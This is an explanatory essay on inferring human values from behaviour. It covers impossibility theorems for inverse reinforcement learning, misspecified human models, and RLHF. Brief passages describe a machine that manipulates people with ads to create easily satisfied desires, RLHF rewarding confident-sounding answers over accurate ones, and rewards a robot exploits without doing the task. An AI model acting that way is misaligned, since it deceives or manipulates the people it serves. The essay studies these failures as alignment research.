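| Anti-greedy: takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact takes that day, 0 for the other lunch | She wants the other lunch every day and always fails to take it |

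An economist who defines preference as choice arrives at the greedy explanation. A machine using that explanation would bring her cake on Monday. A machine using the anti-greedy explanation would bring her fruit on Monday and cake on Friday, and one using the indifferent explanation would have no reason to bring her anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly a machine could serve a person if it knew nothing about her reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy, at least half as large as the largest regret possible. Suppose the machine chooses between two lunches, each worth between −1 and 1. The worst error is to bring a lunch worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. By tossing a coin, the machine can limit its average loss in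 that case to 1, but no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case, and an analyst who thinks the damaging reward functions improbable may reasonably worry less about it. But he needs a reason to think them improbable, and her behaviour doesn't supply one. In Bayesian terms, the probability of her policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. This has no definite value until the analyst chooses P(p), the prior probability of each planner. The earlier calculation of odds from cake and fruit relied on just such a choice, an assumed error rate.

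### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Any set of data fits countless theories, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference, Occam's razor, does not eliminate a planner that contains the woman's whole weekly menu, even though such a planner looks contrived.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Take any planner and reward function that together yield her policy. A program that generates this pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to generate the policy. And a program that generates the policy needs only short additions to generate a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the additions are "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything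 else" and "take the action with the highest reward". So for every pair (p, R) that yields the policy,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is the complexity and c is the length of the additions. Since this holds for the simplest pair too, the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest explanation there is. They look contrived because they contain her lunches and almost nothing else, but every explanation of her lunches has to contain them in some form.

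A similar argument applies to the friend's explanation. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. In the negated version of the friend's explanation, the woman values cake more all week, gets it from Monday to Thursday, and picks the worse lunch on Fridays. This version is about as complex as the friend's but has the opposite reward function.

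Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the additions are short. The results fail in some languages, such as one designed so that the single character 0 stands for the friend's explanation and every other explanation is very long. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this one is clearly rigged, because its designer had to know the right answer beforehand.

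A more serious objection is that a small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is 10 bits shorter starts out about 1,000 times as probable. A language in which "take the highest" is shorter than "take the lowest" could therefore favour the friend's account over its negation. But that preference would come from the choice of language, so it would be the same for someone who really did pick the worse lunch.

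Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include the size of the effect for each. It would also have to include judgments that their choices don't determine. When Slovic and Tversky studied Allais's gambles in 1974, they found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, Occam's razor favours the wrong explanation, and even if it is wrong, the right explanation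 is only about as simple as its negation.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty on slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can detect this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, because the greedy planner and a reward of 0 for everything are already as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is greedy in some situations and indifferent in others.

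### Why more situations do not help

By watching the woman choose under two cake recipes, an analyst can learn whether she likes cake or the sluggishness that follows it, but only if the analyst already knows how her choices depend on her rewards. An analyst who assumes β = 1 and another who assumes β = −1 would infer opposite reward functions from the same choices. Reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged in every environment, so changing the recipe or the canteen cannot reveal which analyst is right.

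This makes the problem worse than ordinary doubt about induction. We can't disprove today that an invisible god will turn off the sun tomorrow, but we can once the sun rises, whereas no lunch the woman chooses in future can disprove the claim that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. As in Kripke's argument about addition, we can't tell from the record that her consistent errors are errors.

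Observing more of a person's behaviour can also fail to rule out more ordinary explanations. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that a machine shouldn't infer from someone's eating cake that she doesn't care about her health. Filan objected that the machine would also see her put on a seatbelt, which would be plenty of evidence that she cared about staying alive. Shah answered that a machine that assumed perfect choices would conclude that people object to violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. The machine can count the seatbelt as evidence about the cake only if it assumes that she has the same attitude to dying whatever the cause, which is sensible but doesn't come from observing her.

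*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards. Instead of only observing users, the paper intervenes to probe their preferences, using methods developed for tampering with a learner's rewards. Such probes can separate explanations that predict different reactions to them, but not an explanation from its negation, because a complete policy already includes how the person would react to every probe.

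The choice of explanation matters more if the machine can change what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products, and infers that they like what they bought. The purchases could mean that the people now want the products, or that the advertisements have made them act against what they want. Even if the machine assigns the first explanation a low probability, giving people a new desire that is very easy to satisfy may still raise its expected reward, as long as acting on that desire does little harm by their original values.

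### Christiano's easy problem

In 2015 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how far unlimited data would go towards resolving the same difficulty. He assumed a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy* goal inference problem, because real analysts have less data and slower computers, but he thought it was still far from solved.

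Someone who only wants to copy a person doesn't need to separate her values from her mistakes, because a table of what she does in each situation is enough. Inferring her goals becomes useful when a machine is supposed to do better than she does, for example by designing a better city than any human planner could. A perfectly accurate model of a planner's behaviour would only reproduce her designs, including the bad ones. To improve on them, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard.

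The usual methods of machine learning don't produce a model that separates values from mistakes, because they select models for predictive accuracy, and models that classify different choices as mistakes can be equally accurate. Simple assumptions about error work in narrow tasks like driving across town, where people behave almost rationally. But Christiano doubted that a full account of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also thought that if researchers found a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it would most likely be something like reproductive success rather than the values they hoped to learn.

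A machine may not need to model every mistake. It could model only those relevant to catastrophic actions, or try to work out what the person would choose with more information and more time to think. Christiano prefers to use people's behaviour to guide deliberation instead of looking for hidden goals behind that behaviour. This avoids listing human errors, but it raises Carlsmith's problem of deciding which kinds of deliberation to trust.

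### How people manage it

People constantly infer one another's values from behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

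This answer concedes much to the critic, who may say that if everybody shares the same assumptions, engineers can build them into machines. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. They say their result is no reason for despair, and that the ideal next step would be to find a minimal set of such assumptions. They deny only that a machine could infer the assumptions from behaviour alone.

Showing that people's assumptions are *correct* is harder. Correct predictions don't show it, because the friend's account of the woman and its negation predict the same lunches. Agreement among her friends doesn't show it either if they all rely on the same assumptions. Asking her doesn't provide an independent check, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says on Tuesday afternoon that she regrets the cake, an analyst who takes this to mean that the cake was a mistake is making a normative assumption,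 though a plausible one.

People don't share all of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and research showing that the order of survey questions affects how people describe their own values. A machine that used shared human assumptions would probably do well in cases where almost everyone agrees, such as scorpions in bedrooms, and less well where people disagree, such as cake.

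Another reply is that the theorem covers only behaviour, and behaviour is only part of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a full house. Her opponent can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the belief that goes with it.

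If an analyst could see how a poker player reached her decision, he could tell whether she was trying to win or to lose. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the second, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the analyst would need to know which quantity in her head represents her chance of winning, and quantities in a brain aren't labelled as variables in a program can be.

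Evidence about the brain could reveal a desire that never affects what a person does, but the analyst would still have to decide whether that desire was one of the person's values. The woman's craving for cake and her concern about her blood sugar are presumably both in her brain. A scan that located them would not show which one the analyst should use to judge whether Tuesday's lunch was a mistake.

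Resource-rational analysis might also provide a prior over planners, if human biases turned out to be the best use of limited thought in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this analysis would be extremely difficult to do. The approach also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

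The theorem doesn't specify how much an analyst has to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that treats errors as noise can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later. A model based on hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

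Some researchers assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to separate values from mistakes, because someone who consistently plans well for one reward function behaves just like someone who consistently plans badly for its negative. So they add one of two further assumptions, each of which leads to an algorithm.

- *Some rewards are known.* The program first learns the planner from tasks in which it knows what the person wanted. It then keeps that planner fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks.
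- *The person is close to optimal.* The program first trains its planner to imitate simulated agents that make no mistakes. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The second assumption is the premise that people are mostly not mistaken, and it enters the program before the program sees any human behaviour.

The planner in both algorithms is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on six types of simulated agent, each with and without random noise, in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, and others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. An algorithm's score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner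 would earn by pursuing the rewards the algorithm inferred.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimal | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the agent was optimal, this version predicted its moves on new maps 72% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Its score was the same for all twelve kinds of agent, so the network may have learned to produce the right moves without using the rewards, like the indifferent planner in the canteen.

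The two learning algorithms did better than either fixed assumption, but all five methods in the table used the same kind of neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, the score for an optimal agent rose to 98%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learning algorithms. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for agents without noise. The exact planner scored between 88% and 99% on the biased ones, even though it assumed they were unbiased. But it scored only 9% on an otherwise optimal agent with Boltzmann noise, compared with 91% for the algorithm that used known rewards.

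Shah told Filan he was surprised that knowing some of the rewards helped so little. He explained that a high score depended mostly on finding the most valuable square, so the test barely measures finer differences in value. He had since become fairly confident that it wouldn't work to learn a reward function from behaviour alone and have a machine optimise it perfectly. He expected a helpful machine to ask questions, read, and check its plans with people, and he expected inference from behaviour to be a small part of its work.

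### Behaviour with the rewards attached

Analysts sometimes know what people want. In the tennis research that Rawat and Rust cite, the server earns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on possible beliefs, the serves are evidence of what the players believe about their chances. Filan mentions experiments that pay people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win and maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much to her as one, because they double her chance of winning.

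In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples pair behaviour with the rewards behind it. They prove that as the number of examples grows, the inferred reward function approaches the best estimate that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network can represent that estimate, that training finds it, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples.

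In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the method worked on behaviour that would mislead ordinary IRL. Some demonstrations consistently reached for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the goal. The network could correct for this because the examples showed how the wrong place related to the right one. In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. On the grids that Shah and colleagues had used, the new method scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of agent.

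The examples replace the assumption about β that is made elsewhere. They are easy to get in a simulator, where the programmers set the rewards, and the main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. When the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without doing the intended task. In the canteen, the examples would have to come from days when someone already knew which lunch the woman valued more, and whoever decided that would be making the normative assumption. Lottery tickets and tennis avoid this problem because hardly anyone disputes what people want from them. But Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from someone's tennis serves may not apply to their lunch choices.

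### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows what an agent is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict its future choices, because those also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much uncertainty remains for AI systems that maximise expected utility. It assumes that the system has learned the true effects of its decisions in its training environment. The observer can also see those effects, but doesn't know what causal model the system uses to predict effects in other environments.

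One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure, and among them B always worked and A worked half the time. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Although B did better at that level in training, the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. The system may believe that B would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. It would then expect A to succeed for 80% of patients and B for 40%, and so prefer A. If it believes the reverse, it expects B to succeed for everyone and A for 20%, and so prefers B. Both beliefs fit everything the system did in training, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

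The bounds narrow if the new situation was common in training. If 80% of the patients in training had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would lead by at least 0.2 under any belief that fits the data, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Observing the system in more environments can also narrow the bounds, because its goal is fixed and each environment rules out some of the causal models it might have. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the system's past behaviour rules out no decision if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

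The same problem arises if the observer doesn't know the system's goal. Suppose the system is pursuing its own idea of health rather than the measured outcome. Without any assumption about how the two are related, its preference between the treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. If the observer can assume that the system's own standard is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the range narrows. The system might then prefer A by as much as 0.64, compared with 0.4 when the observer knew its goal.

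## What happens when the assumed model of mistakes is wrong

Behaviour alone can't show how a person makes mistakes, so an analyst has to assume a model of those mistakes, and it will almost certainly be slightly wrong. The error may have little effect. Suppose the woman in the canteen values fruit more than cake by 0.5, but seeing the cake makes her choose as if it were worth 0.1 more. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 will infer a difference of 0.4, which is close enough for most purposes. But researchers have found cases where a tiny error in the model causes a huge error in the inferred values.

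### What an analyst can misjudge

Steinhardt and Evans list several things an analyst can get wrong about a person, including what the person is able to do. If a commuter never learned to ride a bicycle but the analyst thinks he could cycle to work, the analyst will conclude that he dislikes cycling. An analyst working from video also has to decide what counts as an action. Suppose someone attacks a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex. Software that labels the pilot's blow as an action will treat it as evidence of his values, although he may not have chosen it.

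An analyst can also misjudge what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. Forgetting is especially hard to model. If someone repeatedly resets her password because she forgot it, a program might mistakenly infer that she likes resetting it.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but gets a detail of her plan slightly wrong might be right on only 98. Anyone who picks the more accurate model will pick the one that is wrong about what she wants. The error shows up only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the chosen model predicts that she will ignore it and continue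 the boring task.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should also predict finer details, such as which parts of a task a person does most carefully, and so eventually predict behavior better than a model with the wrong goal. They think this is reasonable but not guaranteed. Programs that treated text as a string of words predicted it better than more complex programs that represented the tree structure of sentences, although linguists had expected the opposite. People's plans are also hard to see in the available data. Internet companies have short records of many people, and even their long records cover only online activity. The data would include a student's evenings with the course notes, but probably not the exam or the job that followed.

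They also simulated what happens when a model doesn't allow for procrastination. A student has nine days to write a paper, which takes 1 unit of effort, and she leaves it until the last possible day. One program assumed that she planned well apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the program's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because its model could explain the whole record only as noise. A second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. A machine that used the first program to decide whether to remind her of the deadline would have stopped just when she needed reminding.

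### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in a mistake model are harmless. Suppose a program assumes people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule f, but they use a different rule g. Given unlimited data, the program finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. They also require that the program find an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

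The results depend on what "equivalent" means. On the weaker standard, two rewards are equivalent if they make the same policies optimal. On the stronger standard, they must also rank all the other policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward.

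| Assumed model | Does it find the right optimal policies? | Does it find the right ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Yes, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Only if the sole error is in the size of β |
| Maximum entropy | For some errors, which have no simple description | Only if the sole error is in the weight on randomness |

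The entry for Boltzmann rationality and optimal policies gives a precise version of the premise that people are mostly not mistaken. A person's errors can follow any pattern, as long as in every situation they choose the best action more often than any other. Errors therefore don't have to follow the exponential formula. This doesn't help with temptation, because someone who values fruit more than cake but takes cake on most days fails the condition.

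The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the analyst observed the person. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even if the model of mistakes was perfect.

### Errors about the future

The analyst must also get the discount factor and the transition probabilities right. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural model fails the weaker standard if either is wrong. They found the result for the discount factor surprising because researchers usually choose that number fairly arbitrarily.

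Suppose the woman in the canteen simply likes cake and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the analyst assumes it is 0.95. One reward that fits her choices under his assumption gives her 40 points for every lunch she begins sluggish, 0 for fruit and −36.61 for cake. Discounted at 0.95, tomorrow's sluggishness is worth 38 today, so cake is worth 1.39 more than fruit, as her 80:20 split requires. Discounted at 0.9, tomorrow's sluggishness is worth only 36, so fruit is worth 0.61 more than cake. A machine that planned her lunches with this reward and the correct discount factor would bring her fruit every day.

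A smaller error in the assumed discount factor can have the same effect. If the analyst assumes 0.91, a reward of 200 for sluggishness and −180.61 for cake also fits her choices, and it also favours fruit by 0.61 at the correct discount factor. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but left the analysis for later. The example shows that their presumption is false unless something limits how large the rewards can be. In their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

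Part of the trouble is that many rewards fit the observed choices, and the analyst picked one arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that most existing methods do this. They propose keeping all the rewards that fit and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them.

Suppose an analyst has narrowed the woman's reward to two candidates, and a machine must bring her cake or fruit for lunch under the lighter recipe. Either she likes cake and prefers it by 1.39, or she ate it for the sluggishness and now prefers fruit by 0.41. If the machine always brings cake, she could lose 0.41 per lunch, and if it always brings fruit, she could lose 1.39. The safest policy is to bring cake about 77% of the time, which limits her average loss to 0.32 whichever candidate is correct. Lazzati and Metelli call this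 smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too high, the designer knows to collect more data before using the machine.

This is better than picking a reward arbitrarily, but it protects the woman only if her true reward is in the set, which the analyst constructed using a mistake model. If her β is really −1 and she values fruit more than cake by 1.39, her true reward isn't in the set. She will then lose an average of 1.07 per lunch with the machine that brings cake 77% of the time, more than three times the supposed maximum.

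### A small error in the model and a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how error in the inferred reward depends on error in the assumed human model. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

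Their first theorem shows that a tiny error in the assumed model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In any environment with a continuous range of actions, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and is most likely to take exactly the observed actions, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards would be more than half the largest possible.

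Their example resembles a dial that a person can set anywhere from 0 to 1. People whose parameter θ is near 0 like low settings, and people whose θ is near 1 like high ones. An analyst sees one person set the dial to 1 and infers that her θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are also oddly attracted to settings in a band around 1. The band is so narrow that they rarely choose a setting in it, and their overall behaviour is almost what the model predicts. Still, they are more likely to choose any given setting inside the band than any given setting outside it, so the person who chose 1 may have a θ below 0.001.

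Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen much in practice, and they are probably right. The construction puts the person's quirk at exactly the actions the analyst happened to observe. A longer record from the same person would consist mostly of low settings.

Their second theorem is optimistic. It assumes that the person's behaviour and the model are both strongly log-concave, meaning that if you plot the logarithm of any action's probability against the reward parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Then

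E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL],

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and the divergence on the right compares the person with the model in the situations she actually encounters. Because the left side is squared, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the error that the theorem allows.

To check the theorem with the lunch example, suppose the woman's β is 1 and the analyst assumes 1.1. From her 80:20 split he infers a gap of 1.26 instead of 1.39, a squared error of 0.016. If he knows the gap is between −1.39 and 1.39, c can be 0.16. The divergence is about 0.0015, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.019.

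Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues expected this to be rare, but found a case in a grid of nine squares. Moving up from the centre is best there if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

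They also bound the divergence for two particular biases, false beliefs about what actions do and excessive discounting. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1.39, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the discounting bound is 6.2. By comparison, the divergence between a woman who takes cake on 80% of days and a model that predicts 20% is only 0.83.

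The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In two settings, smaller errors in the model of the demonstrator went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The first setting was three small gridworlds, where simulated demonstrators could head past squares of lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer, less valuable stopping point. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily, and the program had to infer how much the goal was worth. The second setting was Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

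Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they travelled far enough sideways. The analyst's model mixed this human play with near-perfect play, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of human play rose.

This is decent evidence that gradually improving a human model can gradually improve the inferred reward. But each test had only one unknown number to find. The human models also improved by mixing in more of the behaviour they were supposed to match, so they were bound to approach the truth. A researcher who corrects one bias at a time has no such assurance, because if two biases partly cancel, correcting only one can make the model worse.

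### Why the theorems seem to conflict

Skalse and Abate count any change in the best policy as a failure, however little it matters. If the woman values fruit more than cake by 0.05, but seeing the cake makes it 0.1 more tempting, the analyst will infer that she values cake more by 0.05. Skalse and Abate would say the model has failed, while Hong and colleagues would measure an error of 0.1. A machine that acted on the inference would leave her worse off by 0.05 per lunch.

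The optimistic theorem also assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely. The error from the wrong discount factor depended on choosing a strange reward from the many that fit the data. If the analyst knew that fruit was worth 0 to the woman whether she was sluggish or fresh, he would infer that cake was worth 1.39 whichever discount factor he assumed.

Most importantly, an analyst who doesn't know the woman's true reward can't calculate the divergence in the optimistic theorem, because it compares what she does with what the model predicts for someone with that reward. Suppose again that her β is −1 and the analyst assumes 1. He can fit her lunch choices perfectly by attributing the wrong reward to her. But given her true reward, his model predicts that she takes cake on 20% of days, while she takes it on 80%, so the divergence is 0.83. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem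 implies that no record of her behaviour would reveal this divergence.

Hong and colleagues give a good reason to improve mistake models, but a close fit to behaviour doesn't show that a model has improved. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. He may do so because he is in denial about the risks, not because he values smoking.

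### Comparisons between two answers

Developers of language models mostly use another kind of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward function to these comparisons and then train the model to produce outputs that score highly. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that someone prefers output A to output B as

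P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))].

This is Boltzmann choice with two options, the same formula that gave the value of cake over fruit.

Comparisons therefore have the same weaknesses as evidence that lunch choices have. The data don't determine the size of β, and the analyst assumes that it is positive. The formula also treats any consistent bias in people's judgments as something they value. Suppose people want accurate answers, but a confident tone adds 1 to the score that determines how likely they are to choose an answer, whether or not it is accurate. The fitted reward function will give 1 point for confidence, and a language model trained on it will learn to sound confident.

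Comparisons have one clear advantage in that the analyst knows the options, because he supplied them. With most other behaviour he has to guess. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that researchers can treat many kinds of behaviour as choices by specifying a "grounding" and the set of options the person had, whether or not anyone listed them. The grounding translates each option into something the robot might do, so that the reward function can score it. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before.

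| What the person does | Her options | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two recorded routes | The two routes | The route she picked |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route she showed |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The robot stopping where it is |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction she might have given | All routes that miss the rug, with equal probability |
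| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room might be in | The past behaviour that would have left it like that |

Considering the options a person passed up can prevent silly inferences. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but if the person had wanted that, she would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this because it compares her instruction with the others she could have given. The type of feedback she chooses is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it back on course presumably thinks a nudge wouldn't have been enough.

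The method's accuracy depends on correctly listing the options a person had, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If someone lets a robot carry on because she can't reach the switch, a robot that assumes she could have switched it off will count her inaction as approval. This is the same error as thinking the commuter dislikes cycling.

### How reliable to assume people are

Different kinds of feedback may need different values of β. Steering a robot arm through a task is harder than picking the better of two videos, so people's demonstrations may reflect what they want less closely than their comparisons do. Researchers have often used one value for every kind of feedback, usually 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much this matters.

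Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the woman values cake 1.39 more than fruit but takes fruit once by mistake. If the analyst assumes β = 1, this choice is 4-to-1 evidence for the opposite reward, under which she values fruit 1.39 more than cake. If he assumes β = 5, it is 1,024-to-1 evidence (4 to the power 5), and he would need to see her choose cake on many days to change his mind. Underestimating β just makes him slower to draw conclusions. They recommend erring on the low side if no good estimate is available.

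They estimated β by giving people a known reward function, asking for feedback based on it, and measuring how closely the feedback followed it. In simulations with very noisy feedback, a program that used this estimate did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true β. The estimate also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the program often did much worse than one given a correct model of the bias, so adjusting β at best only partly corrects systematic error.

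The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is most useful. Suppose the canteen sells 100 dishes and the analyst only wants to know whether the woman prefers cake or fruit. If she chooses almost at random from the whole menu, about 98 of every 100 choices will be other dishes, which give him almost no information about this preference. If he offers her only cake and fruit, he learns a little from every choice. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the program learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when people were unreliable, and more from demonstrations when they were reliable. Jeon and colleagues had found it best to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons, but that rule may fail if people demonstrate badly. If a program chooses its own questions, a wrong β can lead it both to ask the wrong question and to misinterpret the answer.

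Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations in a gridworld with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The benefit was especially large when the program chose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is too few to show how big these effects usually are. The method also requires people to adopt a goal that the experimenter gives them. They can do this on a grid of coloured squares, but an experimenter can't assign the woman's values at lunch and then measure how well she pursues them.

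### Beliefs about the machine being trained

People who compare two outputs may also consider something that neither output shows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who watches recordings of both drives might prefer the inland route, even if the car drove perfectly along the cliff, because she doubts that it could do so again. Standard RLHF assumes that she judges only what the recordings show, so it would infer that she likes long drives.

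They tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. Before the comparisons, one group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious car more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015).

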